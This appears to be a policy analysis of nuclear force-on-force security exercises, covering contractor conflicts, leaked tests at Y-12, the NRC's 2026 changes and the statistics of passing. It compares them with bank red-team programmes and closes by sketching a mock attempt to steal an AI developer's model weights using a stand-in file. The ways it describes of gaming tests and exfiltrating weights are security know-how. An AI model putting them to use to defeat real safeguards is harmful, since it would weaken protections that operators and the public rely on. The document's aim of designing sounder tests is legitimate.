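In June 2004 NEI hired the Wackenhut Corporation to run the composite adversary force. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at 30 of the country's 64 nuclear power plants, according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO). POGO's Danielle Brian wrote to the NRC's chairman that nobody would trust the results when Wackenhut attackers tested Wackenhut guards. Her letter also cited the Energy Department's inspector general, who had reported in January 2004 that Wackenhut personnel cheated in a 2003 exercise at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

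The company had an obvious reason to go easy on its own guards. An NRC official also wondered whether it might attack its competitors' sites more aggressively.

The NRC replied that it designed, ran and judged the exercises itself, and that its people would notice attackers who weren't trying. The industry made three commitments:

- the manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of the division that supplied the guards;
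- the force would recruit from all plants, including those that Wackenhut's competitors guarded;
- no member would attack his or her home plant.

NEI said it chose Wackenhut for its experience, and NEI's chief nuclear officer, Marvin Fertel, said three military veterans would develop the attacks, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2005). Wackenhut argued that any security firm with the right skills would face the same suspicion, because security firms guarded every plant. An NRC commissioner pointed out that the old system had been worse, because plants had used their own guards as the attackers.

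In its May 2006 report, the Inspector General's office considered the companies' precautions reasonable, and its staff saw no sign of cheating at the three exercises they attended. But it found that nobody could guarantee that Wackenhut's attackers and guards were separate. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. NEI could check where the attackers came from, but had to take the chief executive's word about who reported to him.

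The investigators also found that the NRC was sending out its exercise schedule earlier than necessary. An employee on loan to NEI from a licensee may have passed on information about the date of an exercise at one of that licensee's plants. In March 2006 the Wackenhut manager responsible for keeping the attackers apart from the guards moved to an operations job elsewhere in the company.

In June 2003 the Energy Department offered to provide the NRC with both attackers and controllers. NRC staff didn't mention the offer in their written advice to the commissioners, though the investigators thought they should have. However, the department would probably have used a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no power plants, which would have reduced the conflict of interest but not removed it. The department's likely choice also suggests Wackenhut was right that few firms could do the work.

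None of this shows that anyone rigged an NRC exercise. Observers can easily spot an attacker who gives up, but would find it harder to spot one who deliberately chose the slightly worse of two routes. Having the NRC write the scenario and approve the attackers' plan was the best protection against this second kind of cheating. A regulator of AI developers might need the same protection if it hired its red teams from firms that also sell security to the developers.

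### What counts as a failure

At the start of the 2026 cycle, an exercise could have three outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards kept the attackers from destroying or disabling the whole target set |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed or disabled every part of the target set |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so much that the inspectors couldn't determine the outcome |

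The result depends on what happens to the equipment, not on the number of casualties. If the target set is two pumps and the attackers destroy one, the defence is effective even if many guards "die". The guards can also beat the attackers and still get an indeterminate result if they do it in a way the plant's strategy and training didn't anticipate. The NRC is testing whether the plan works, and the guards might not improvise as well next time.

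Afterwards the inspectors, the plant's security managers and the participants discuss what happened, and the NRC makes the final decision. If the exercise exposes a deficiency, the inspectors stay at the plant until the licensee has put compensatory measures in place, which are temporary substitutes such as an extra guard where a barrier was too weak. The NRC later reviews the licensee's plan for a permanent repair and may issue a violation. It describes violations to the public only in general terms.

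The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. An ineffective exercise has normally led to a green finding, which is surprisingly mild given that the mock attackers have just shown that a real attack could have damaged the reactor core. The finding itself has little effect on the licensee, so the main pressure comes from having to correct the weakness.

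### The vote of April 2026

On April 3, 2026, the NRC's commissioners approved a smaller programme of security inspections. The agency's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the saving at about half the resources. The staff had estimated that inspections would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, assuming two exercises during a single visit and no separate observation of the licensee's own exercise. The commissioners chose one exercise and kept the observation, so the final total may differ.

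Two new procedures replace eight of the 11 old ones, and cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the memorandum recording the decision, also changes the exercises in stages:

| | Before the vote | Until the cycle ends in 2028 | After the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the exercise | The NRC | The NRC | The licensee, with the NRC observing |
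| Who chooses the target | The NRC | The NRC | The NRC |
| Who writes the scenario | The NRC | The licensee if it wants to, with NRC approval | The licensee has a say; a transition plan is due by June 2028 |
| Attackers and laser equipment | An NRC-approved force with NRC equipment | The same | The NRC plans to move away from both |
| How the NRC describes the result | Effective, ineffective or indeterminate | By the lessons and corrections | By the lessons and corrections |

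Under the staff's proposal, an ineffective exercise would no longer lead to a finding by itself. Inspectors would still record any weaknesses and check that the licensee corrected them.

The staff also told the commissioners about two changes that didn't need a vote. The industry is developing a scoring system to limit how many features of the design basis threat a single exercise can include. Exercises will also no longer include certain tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly, such as entering through a narrow unattended opening in the boundary. Inspectors will assess those tactics by other means. The staff worried that this second change might lead people to think exercises don't test the whole threat, and the exercises will indeed not test the omitted tactics.

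### The case for the changes and against them

Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that licensees would make the scenarios more realistic because "they know their facilities better than we do". Licensees already write the scenarios for their emergency drills, and the NRC reviews them. Groom also thought both sides would learn more if they worried less about who won. NRC staff had found that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and led to disputes over scenarios. Simulations and time-outs can distort a result, so it can be unfair to penalise a plant for a single bad night. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly.

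Edwin Lyman argued in *The Industry's War of Attrition on Force-on-Force Inspections* (2017) that inspectors need to be able to surprise the guards, while licensees hate losing and so want exercises to be predictable. He built on this argument in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), where he compared the future exercises to professional wrestling.

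Groom's point about local knowledge can support either side. A licensee that knows where its defence is weakest could write a scenario that tests that spot or one that avoids it. The NRC has to approve the scenario, but its staff estimated that reviewing a licensee's scenario would take 32 hours, compared with 96 hours to write and approve their own.

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the NRC staff's own background paper, which lists three main safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standardised equipment from the NRC, and scenarios that the NRC writes. None applies when the NRC merely observes a licensee's exercise, which is the only kind that will remain after 2028. The NRC would still choose the target, and the transition plan could replace the safeguards, but the agency has decided to give them up without yet deciding what will replace them.

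Lyman also says that the change violates the instructions Congress gave the NRC, but this is less clear. The law tells the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises and to reduce conflicts of interest, but only as far as the NRC considers "necessary and appropriate". The agency could argue that watching an exercise someone else runs still counts as conducting an evaluation. That would be an odd reading if Congress meant to prevent this arrangement, and the history suggests that it may have.

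Before September 11, the industry proposed running its own exercises with the NRC as an observer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's exercises, called the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The Union of Concerned Scientists says the agency was about to adopt it when the attacks made it politically impossible, and that Congress then wrote NRC-run exercises into law. NEI asked again for industry-run exercises in July 2025. The NRC's staff didn't recommend the idea in their February 2026 paper, but the commissioners adopted it.

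The new way of describing results will also limit what outsiders can learn. The NRC reports to Congress every year on its security inspections, and the staff noted that they would have to change the report's format because there would be no more formal outcomes to include. Congress would then no longer see how many plants had failed to stop the attackers.

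## What the exercises have found and what a pass can prove

The NRC's yearly reports to Congress are the best public evidence of how well American nuclear plant guards do against mock attackers, though the reports will soon stop listing formal outcomes. Guards now lose much less often than they did in the 1990s. The results are weaker evidence of how guards would do against real attackers, because a plant can raise its score either by improving its defence or by learning how to do well on the test.

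### The record since 1991

The NRC has run mock attacks regularly at power plants since 1991, according to its July 2014 fact sheet, *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, or 47 per cent, the guards failed to stop the attackers from causing a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. These figures come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which says that the embarrassed industry then pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it that summer, but restarted it after David Orrik, who led the exercises, filed an internal dissent, other staff backed him, and the dispute reached the press. The 47 per cent figure doesn't cover the exercises between the restart and September 11, 2001.

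The guards didn't lose any of the early redesigned exercises, which began in November 2004. The NRC (2007) told Congress that it had carried out 128 exercises during 44 inspections of power plants by the end of 2006, and that the attackers never destroyed a complete target set. Four were inconclusive because of long safety stops, poor control or faulty equipment, which leaves 124 clear results.

Since 2012 the guards have lost an exercise or two in most years:

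| Period | Inspections | Exercises the guards lost |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 to December 2006 | 44 | 0 |
| 2012 | 23 | 1 |
| 2013 | 23 | 1 |
| 2014 | 23 | 1 |
| 2018 | 21 | 1 |
| 2019 | – | 1 |
| 2020 | – | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 1 |
| 2022 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | 18 | 1 |
| 2024 | – | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 2 |

The table has gaps for 2007 to 2011 and 2015 to 2017. The losses from 2018 onwards come from NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. The 2012 figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2013 figures come from that year's NRC report. For 2014, Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* mentions only a failure to protect components of a target set, so the attackers may not have destroyed all of it. The other inspection counts come from Daily Energy Insider's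 *Nuclear Regulatory Commission releases security inspection report* (2019), Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Publishes Annual Report to Congress on Nuclear Security Inspections* and Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024). The pandemic disrupted the programme, so the zero for 2020 is weaker evidence than the other zeros.

The 2025 inspections included 33 exercises. The guards won 30 and lost two, and the NRC graded the other "marginal", meaning that the attackers had destroyed only part of the target set. Inspectors cancelled three more, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

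The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. This is about right, since guards lost five exercises in 76 NRC inspections across 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025, or roughly one for every 15.

### Why guards lose less often

Part of the fall comes from a change in measurement. The 1990s figure is the share of plants that failed, while the recent reports count exercises, and a plant that faces several exercises has several chances to lose. If each plant in the 1990s had faced three independent exercises, as plants did after 2004, a 47 per cent failure rate among plants would correspond to losing about 19 per cent of exercises. The guards lost 6 per cent of exercises in 2025, which is still a large improvement, but much smaller than a drop from 47 to 6 per cent.

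Plants also became harder to attack. After September 11 the NRC ordered them to add guards, patrols and security posts, keep vehicles further away, and limit guards' working hours. NRC inspectors spent about 40 staff-weeks on security at reactors in 2000, not counting the exercises, and about 400 in 2005. Guards were winning more often even though the NRC had made the attackers in the design basis threat stronger. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, says plants' performance has improved significantly.

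The mock attackers changed too, but accounts differ about how. The NRC says that the old teams often included the plants' own guards, which would mean that today's guards are beating better attackers than the ones who won at 27 plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the NRC provided the old attackers. In that case, a force managed by the industry has replaced an independent one, which may explain some of the improvement.

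Results from the two periods are also hard to compare because the method of scoring hits changed. Before the NRC introduced laser equipment, participants aimed mock weapons at each other, and a controller decided who counted as dead based on the distance, the available cover and the number of shots. Those judgements could have favoured either side.

The less flattering explanation is that guards have had more practice. Before 2001 a plant faced the NRC's mock attackers about once every eight years. Since then the NRC has completed seven three-year cycles, and licensees hold their own exercises every year. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, every officer takes part in numerous drills and exercises against a mock adversary each year. After each inspection in the early cycles, NRC staff also shared lessons with a working group of security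 managers from across the industry. All this should make guards better both at stopping terrorists and at NRC exercises, and the yearly counts can't separate the two effects.

### Guards who saw the scenarios

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. The Energy Department owns the site and tests its guards much as the NRC tests those of its licensees. On June 26, 2003, the Y-12 guards won all four scenarios of a test. The site manager became suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two.

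The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two guards due to take part in the test had watched simulations of all four scenarios the day before. Both denied that this affected what they did or what they told others. But when the investigators watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. They didn't establish that the two guards had used what they saw, so simply calling the episode cheating goes slightly beyond the evidence.

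The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described a pattern of similar conduct at Oak Ridge, where Y-12 is located, going back to the mid-1980s and involving several contractors:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would go for, and whether they would stage a diversion.
- A guard followed the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare.
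- Guards parked trucks where they would provide cover during the fight.
- Managers replaced weaker guards with the best ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby.
- Guards disabled their laser sensors by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

No documents confirmed or refuted these accounts. Two employees whom others had named denied passing on secret information. They said that the company trained its guards to defend the site's most vulnerable places, which tests were also likely to target, so a guard could mistake good preparation for a leak. This is a plausible explanation for some of the claims, but it doesn't explain the claim that managers told guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks before an exercise, or the claim about the Vaseline.

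A leak ruins a test because a weak site then passes as easily as a strong one. Suppose an inspector thinks a site is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong sites win 95 per cent of exercises when the plan hasn't leaked, while weak ones win half. After one win, the chance that the site is strong rises from 50 to 66 per cent, and after three wins it reaches 87 per cent. But if guards at a weak site know the plan and win 95 per cent of the time too, the chance is still 50 per cent after three wins.

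The manager at Y-12 noticed the problem only because the guards won four exercises when the simulations had predicted fewer wins. Testers could likewise record the result they expect from each exercise, then investigate surprising wins as carefully as losses. The Inspector General's office was also troubled that the contractor supplying the guards had helped to plan the test, and it recommended separating the two jobs more strictly.

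### Three activists at a highly rated site

In 2012 Y-12 had a long-standing reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the United States, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Early on July 28, an 82-year-old nun, Megan Rice, and two other peace activists, men aged 57 and 63, cut through three fences and reached the building that held the site's highly enriched uranium. They hung banners, painted Bible verses on the building and hammered on its walls.

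The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms had gone off and that the failures came afterwards. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. One officer checked the alarm with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow, and missed the intruders although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he hadn't noticed the activists until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

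Officials had reported for at least two years that security at the site was working well. The department's local office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and headquarters based its high ratings on those reports, so the approval at all three levels largely reflected the contractors' opinion of their own work. *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), written by two staff members of the watchdog group POGO for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that a 2011 evaluation rated security "excellent" and "good", although the site had not had a full force-on-force test since 2009.

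Outside inspections had done better. In 2010, government investigators found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards at Y-12, according to a Washington Post story that the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) excerpted. Their reports were classified, and the break-in suggests that the department did too little in response.

The site had also passed a test two months before the break-in. An assessment in May 2012 found that its systems had a high probability of detecting intruders, but the assessors had looked only at the alarms, and during the break-in the guards misinterpreted them. Routine equipment checks were even narrower, because staff confirmed that a device was sending a signal without checking that all its features worked. A feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone was broken, and nobody knew how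 long it had been that way.

A force-on-force exercise might have exposed the dead camera and the backlog of repairs. It would have been a poor test of whether guards take alarms seriously on an ordinary night, because guards in an exercise know to within several hours when an attack will come and would be unlikely to mistake hammering for maintenance. The guards the activists met were used to false alarms and to workmen turning up unannounced in the dark.

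The activists got much closer to the uranium than anyone relying on the site's ratings would have expected. But the break-in doesn't show that thieves could have taken it, because the activists never got inside the building, and after a supervisor arrived, the site locked down and sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles.

A month later, another test leaked. Inspectors reviewing the site's security had prepared a written test of the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy, with the answers, in a patrol vehicle. The inspectors had given the test to the company running the site to check for accuracy, partly because federal officials often lacked the knowledge to check it themselves. It then went to the guard contractor, whose supervisors passed it around as a training aid. The supervisors denied any intention to cheat, but the DOE Office of Inspector General's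 *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) treats their denial as questionable. A regulator that needed an AI developer's engineers to check whether a mock attack was realistic would run the same risk of a leak.

### What a run of wins supports

Honest wins also prove less than one might expect. Suppose the attackers have the same chance, p, of defeating the guards in every exercise, and that the exercises are independent. The chance that the guards win n exercises in a row is:

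(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would make such a run a 5 per cent fluke. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below shows how long it would take a plant to collect the wins at one exercise every three years, which is all that the NRC plans to observe after 2028. At two every three years, the rate in 2025, it would take half as long:

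| Wins in a row | Upper bound on the chance of defeat | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 |
| 3 | 63% | 9 |
| 20 | 14% | 60 |
| 60 | 5% | 180 |
| 299 | 1% | 897 |

Three wins in three exercises can't, on their own, rule out that a plant would lose more than half the time, though its guards may be excellent. Other evidence, such as measured delay times and simulations, may justify more confidence, but that confidence would come mostly from the other evidence and not from the wins. Waiting 180 years for more wins isn't practical, because by then the plant's guards and equipment would have changed and its reactor would probably be gone.

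Combining results from many plants gives a larger sample. None of the 124 clear results from 2004 to 2006 was a defeat, which puts the upper bound on the average defeat rate across plants at about 2.4 per cent. But an individual plant could be worse than the average, and a few exercises might not reveal it. A plant whose guards would lose 30 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of winning three exercises in a row.

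The average may also change. The two losses in 33 exercises in 2025 come to 6 per cent, well above the earlier bound. This could easily be chance, since a true rate of 2.4 per cent would produce at least two losses in 33 exercises nearly one time in five. But the 2025 results alone would give an upper bound of about 18 per cent.

### Attackers who choose the route and the night

The formula treats a real attack as one more draw from the same set of exercises. Real attackers choose their route, so even these bounds are too optimistic. At the earlier site with three entry routes, intruders succeed 5, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. If 20 exercises were split evenly between the two better-defended routes, the guards would have about a one in five chance of winning them all. If they did, the formula would give an upper bound of 14 per cent on intruders' chance of success, but an intruder who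 had found the third route would succeed 40 per cent of the time.

NRC inspectors target a plant's weaknesses, so defeating their scenario is stronger evidence of security than defeating an arbitrary one. How much stronger depends on whether the inspectors search for weaknesses as well as a real attacker would. They have the plant's own documents and advice from special forces, which few terrorists could match. But they have one week on site to plan, while an attacker with a patient insider might have a year.

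Attackers can also choose the conditions. The NRC rightly cancels exercises in dangerous weather, as it did twice in 2025, but a real attacker might wait for that weather because storms can blind cameras and set off false alarms.

The exercises aren't fully independent either. Three exercises in one week may involve many of the same guards, controllers and attackers, so they provide less evidence than three spread over several years. But a plant changes over several years, so an old win may be evidence about a fence or guard force that no longer exists.

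### Faults that only an attack exposes

Exercises are therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that a site is secure. At one plant, the mock attackers found the keys to a security vehicle in an unprotected place and used the vehicle in their attack. The guards still won, and the plant hadn't broken any rule, but its managers changed the procedure. An auditor reading the security plan would probably have missed this fault, since the plan presumably didn't cover where people left the keys.

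The 2025 figures are consistent with this. NRC inspectors completed 27 checks of security training and 22 reviews of target sets at power plants with no findings, but guards lost two exercises that year. The lost exercises may have been at plants other than the ones inspected, so the comparison is only suggestive. In February 2026 the NRC's staff wrote that exercises reveal fewer weaknesses than they once did, but that guards still lose some exercises despite many earlier inspections.

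Other inspections find security faults that an exercise can't. In 2025, 26 cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, while 18 force-on-force inspections produced five. A plant could therefore defeat every armed attacker in an exercise and still have faults in its computer security. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as plants' programmes mature.

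Exercises often lead licensees to add fences, locks, sensors, lights or guards, even when the licensees win. A change becomes a lasting requirement once the licensee writes it into its security plan. The NRC sometimes returns to check, and three of the 25 inspections it planned for 2014 were follow-ups.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* (2013), Dave Lochbaum saw some good in the guards' only loss of 2012, because people might suspect the exercises were too easy if the guards always won. He was less impressed by the success rate of about 98 per cent, given what failure in the other 2 per cent would mean in a real attack, and he asked how guards would do against attackers who came unannounced or in larger numbers.

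Advance notice is hard to avoid, but Wackenhut, the guard contractor at Y-12, found a partial remedy after managers there learned that standby guards had been joining tests. Organisers recorded where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. This stops a site from adding people for the exercise, though it doesn't make the attack a surprise. Small unannounced tests could measure the everyday alertness that failed in 2012, but a guard who didn't know about the test might shoot the tester.

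Rehearsal is a weaker objection, because exercises are partly meant to make plants prepare. A new barrier or better shooting by the guards still protects the plant after the exercise, while putting the best guards on shift and parking a truck in a useful place helps only during it. Inspectors could distinguish lasting improvements from temporary ones fairly easily by comparing staffing and positions on the night of the exercise with the records of ordinary nights.

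Time-outs, simulated explosives and controllers' rulings can distort a result in either direction. The NRC sets aside the worst cases, as in 2013, when it declared two exercises indeterminate because the plants' controllers had performed badly. The limit on the number of attackers, however, comes from the design basis threat, which the exercise is meant to test the plant against. If that limit is too low, the NRC has to correct the design basis threat rather than the exercise.

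Advance notice and temporary preparation both help the guards, so they weaken the evidence from a win much more than the evidence from a loss. Guards who lose to a force of limited size after weeks of warning would probably do no better on an ordinary night. The licensee may fairly dispute a controller's ruling, but if the ruling stands, the mock attackers have shown how to exploit a weakness in the plant.

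## What a mock attack on an AI developer would involve

The design basis threat includes a cyber attack, but the NRC doesn't test a plant's computers with mock attacks, as it does the guards. Inspectors instead check computer security mainly by reading documents, interviewing staff and looking at equipment. The nuclear method is therefore least developed for the attack that matters most to an AI developer. Financial regulators and the US government's own red teams have more experience of testing computers by attacking them, and a developer's test could take most of its steps from their tests.

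### How the NRC checks a plant's computers

Section 73.54 of the federal regulations, issued in 2009, requires each nuclear power plant to protect the digital systems it relies on for safety, security and emergencies. Plants keep these systems off the internet. Each licensee writes a cyber security plan for the NRC to approve, and inspectors check whether the licensee follows it. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants wrote their plans from a Nuclear Energy Institute template, which sets out 147 controls. This approach is closer to RAND's lists of measures than to a force-on-force exercise.

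The NRC inspects nuclear plants' cybersecurity separately from its force-on-force exercises. This separation isn't new, since Power Magazine listed cyber security among the NRC's routine inspections for 2014, apart from force-on-force. The inspectors send their first request for documents 120 days before they arrive. Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity*, two inspectors and an outside expert then spend a week at the plant examining how the licensee protects three critical systems, which takes about 70 hours. The agency now inspects less often and expects to carry out 19 of these inspections a year, down from 27.

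The procedure does offer one option that resembles a mock attack. A licensee can build a virtual copy of its network and attack the copy while the NRC watches. The inspectors judge whether the copy reasonably matches the real network and whether the attack was a realistic challenge. If they are satisfied, they shorten the rest of the inspection, which cuts the time budgeted from about 70 hours to about 45. The NRC leaves the faults that a licensee finds this way out of its inspection report, so the licensee has less reason to make the attack easy, but outsiders learn less.

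Attacking a copy of a plant's computers keeps the test away from the reactor. But the copy may lack mistakes in the real system that nobody knows about, such as a connection that an engineer set up years ago and forgot. An AI developer has less reason to accept this drawback, because a test that goes wrong on its live computers might interrupt a service or spoil a training run, whereas one at a nuclear plant could stop the reactor from being cooled.

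NRC inspections have identified hundreds of deficiencies since 2022. The agency's Inspector General considers the programme fundamentally robust, although the guidance is unclear in places. But a list of deficiencies doesn't show whether an intruder could combine several of them to reach something important. The details may change, because the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released with the proposed security rule in June, include two on cyber security.

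### Secret attacks on working banks

British regulators have arranged mock attacks on financial firms' computers since 2014, under the CBEST programme. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says that regulators can ask a firm to take a test as part of ordinary supervision or after an incident, and that a firm can also volunteer. The firm hires two kinds of accredited specialist, one to work out who might attack it and how, and the other to carry out the mock attack.

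The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* divides the work into four phases:

1. In the first six weeks or so, the regulator chooses the services to test. The firm lists the computer systems behind them, and the two agree on what the attackers should try to do to those systems.
2. For about ten weeks, the intelligence specialists study the firm as an attacker would and write scenarios based on real attacks.
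3. For about 14 weeks, the testers plan and carry out the attack, trying to reach agreed objectives, or "flags".
4. In about four weeks, the firm settles a plan for repairs. The regulator then follows the repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if necessary.

The phases add up to 34 weeks, but the average project takes nine to 12 months.

The testers attack the firm's live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. Inside the firm, only a small control group knows about the test. The group is drawn from the top of the chain for reporting security incidents and usually includes one expert for each system under test. It can halt the attack at any time if it thinks the attack may cause damage, and it must tell the regulator if the test is no longer secret.

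A nuclear plant can't keep its exercises secret in this way because its guards carry real weapons. A computer test can therefore measure whether staff notice an attack on an ordinary day, which force-on-force exercises mostly can't. The guards at Y-12 failed at this in 2012.

CBEST also addresses the risk that testers might go easy on their client. The firm must report testers who manipulate the results, and the testers must report a firm that leaves out its weak systems, warns its security staff or presses for a more lenient report. The regulators also encourage firms to hire different testers each time. The firm still pays the testers, but these measures make collusion riskier for both.

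Real attackers may have months to prepare, and they don't have to obey the law. To compensate, the firm gives the specialists information about its organisation and systems at the start. If the testers later get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the next system, so that they can test the defences further in. The regulator has to agree, and the testers record the help in their report. At the end, they say what they think they could have achieved with more time and resources.

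The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these tests. The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and they succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per test. That total is hard to interpret without the number that failed, and the summary doesn't give the share of tests in which the testers reached their objectives. The weaknesses are more informative because so many were basic. Firms had unpatched systems and weak passwords, employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some help desks barely checked who was calling. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving their systems, which is how a theft from an AI developer would happen.

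CBEST isn't a pass or fail test, and the published summary names no firms. The NRC is moving towards describing its exercises in a similar way, by lessons and corrections instead of outcomes. This approach is reasonable for a regulator that wants firms to cooperate, but the public can't tell from it whether a particular bank is safe.

### The European version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires many of the EU's largest financial firms, including the banks regulators consider most important to the financial system, to undergo tests like these. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which are stricter than the British guide on several points that a regulator of AI developers would need to settle.

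The attack must last at least 12 weeks and use at least three scenarios. One scenario can involve a fictional future threat, but the rest must reflect threats that the intelligence specialists have identified. The firm can use its own staff as attackers, but must hire outside testers for every third test. An outside team needs insurance, five references, a manager with at least five years' experience, and at least two other testers with two years' experience each. The rules strongly recommend that the officials who manage a test not supervise the same firm during the test.

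The control team can give the attackers help (a "leg-up"), or suspend the attack if it threatens to damage data or disrupt an important service. As a last resort, and with the regulator's approval, the firm can switch to a limited "purple team" exercise, in which the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) work together. For example, the defenders might catch the attackers and then release them to carry on. Time spent on this exercise counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a firm could meet it without 12 weeks of secret attack.

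After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The attackers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks, the two sides must replay the attack and defence step by step, and the firm must hold a purple team exercise on the weaknesses and on anything the attackers didn't have a chance to test. The firm then has to explain the root cause of each problem, propose a repair and put someone in charge of it. At the end, the regulator attests that the firm followed the rules for the test, not that the defence held.

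### Eight months with a federal agency

The US government also runs mock attacks on its own agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can look for weaknesses in federal computer systems without warning the agencies that run them. In 2023 it spent about eight months testing a large, unnamed civilian agency. Its red team first imitated a state's hackers without notice, trying to take control of the agency's network and find routes into others. For the last three months, it worked with the agency's defenders to improve their ability to detect intruders.

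The red team gained control of both main parts of the network, reached the most sensitive systems and got into another organisation with a trusted connection to the agency. The defenders didn't detect the team during the first phase, even after it switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to see what they would notice. That phase lasted five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

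The attackers left their traces in the agency's records so that the defenders could reconstruct the attack. The agency could understand its full extent only by combining records of individual computers, internal and outgoing traffic, and logins. CISA also blamed slow bureaucracy and scattered teams, problems that an inspector checking individual controls could easily miss.

The result from one agency is weak evidence of how other organisations would do, and CISA may have published this case because it was so instructive. But the test shows that a competent team can go unnoticed for months. A shorter attack might have found the same openings without showing how long the defenders would remain unaware of them.

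### A test for one developer

Suppose an AI developer believes it has reached SL3, the level that should stop RAND's third attacker class, OC3. The class covers both ten experienced professionals with $1 million and a single insider with legitimate access. Each needs its own scenario, since the developer might stop one and not the other. A third scenario could start by assuming, for example, that a state has already tampered with a supplier's equipment.

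Whoever orders the test then has to decide what the testers know and can access on the first day. The outside team could start with a description of the company, as a bank's testers do, which saves the time criminals would spend gathering that information. The mock insider needs a working account with the permissions of, say, a member of the research team. The Bank of England's guide suggests using real employees' profiles and devices, because a new account might reveal the test.

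The testers shouldn't take the real weights, because real attackers could then steal them from the testers' computers. The developer can instead plant a stand-in, a file of the same size and format that contains a model of no value. The stand-in needs a plausible name and the same protection as the real weights. Otherwise, the testers will have an unrealistically easy target and the defenders may ignore alarms about it. The developer should also run the stand-in on some of its working machines, because weights are hardest to protect while a computer is using them.

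The stand-in can't reveal copies of the real weights that the developer has forgotten. If an engineer once left the real weights on an unprotected server, the testers might find them and never need the stand-in. They should then stop, prove without copying the weights that they could have read them, and report the find at once. Reaching the real weights would count as a success for the testers, just as taking the stand-in would.

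The control group could consist of a senior executive, someone with authority over incident response and an expert on each system involved. It needs the authority to step in if the security staff discover the mock intruders and are about to call the police or shut down a data centre. But it should wait as long as it safely can, because the test also measures how the staff respond.

The limits should protect users above all. Testers wouldn't read customers' conversations, change a model that customers are using or slow the service down. They would attack only agreed systems, and their tools would stop working after an agreed date. They would have to remove everything they installed and delete any passwords they obtained, as the EU's rules require. The control group could halt the test, but it should record the reason each time because it might otherwise be tempted to stop an attack that was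 about to succeed.

Success needs an exact definition before the attack starts. For the attackers, it could be a complete, usable copy of the stand-in outside the developer's network. For the defenders, an alarm by itself shouldn't count as detection, since staff may dismiss it. They would have to recognise an intrusion and act on it. The testers and the control group should record the time of each important event, as in this invented example:

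| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| Testers enter the network | 9 |
| They can read the stand-in file | 30 |
| They start copying it out | 31 |
| Staff recognise an intrusion | 41 |
| Staff stop the copying | 43 |

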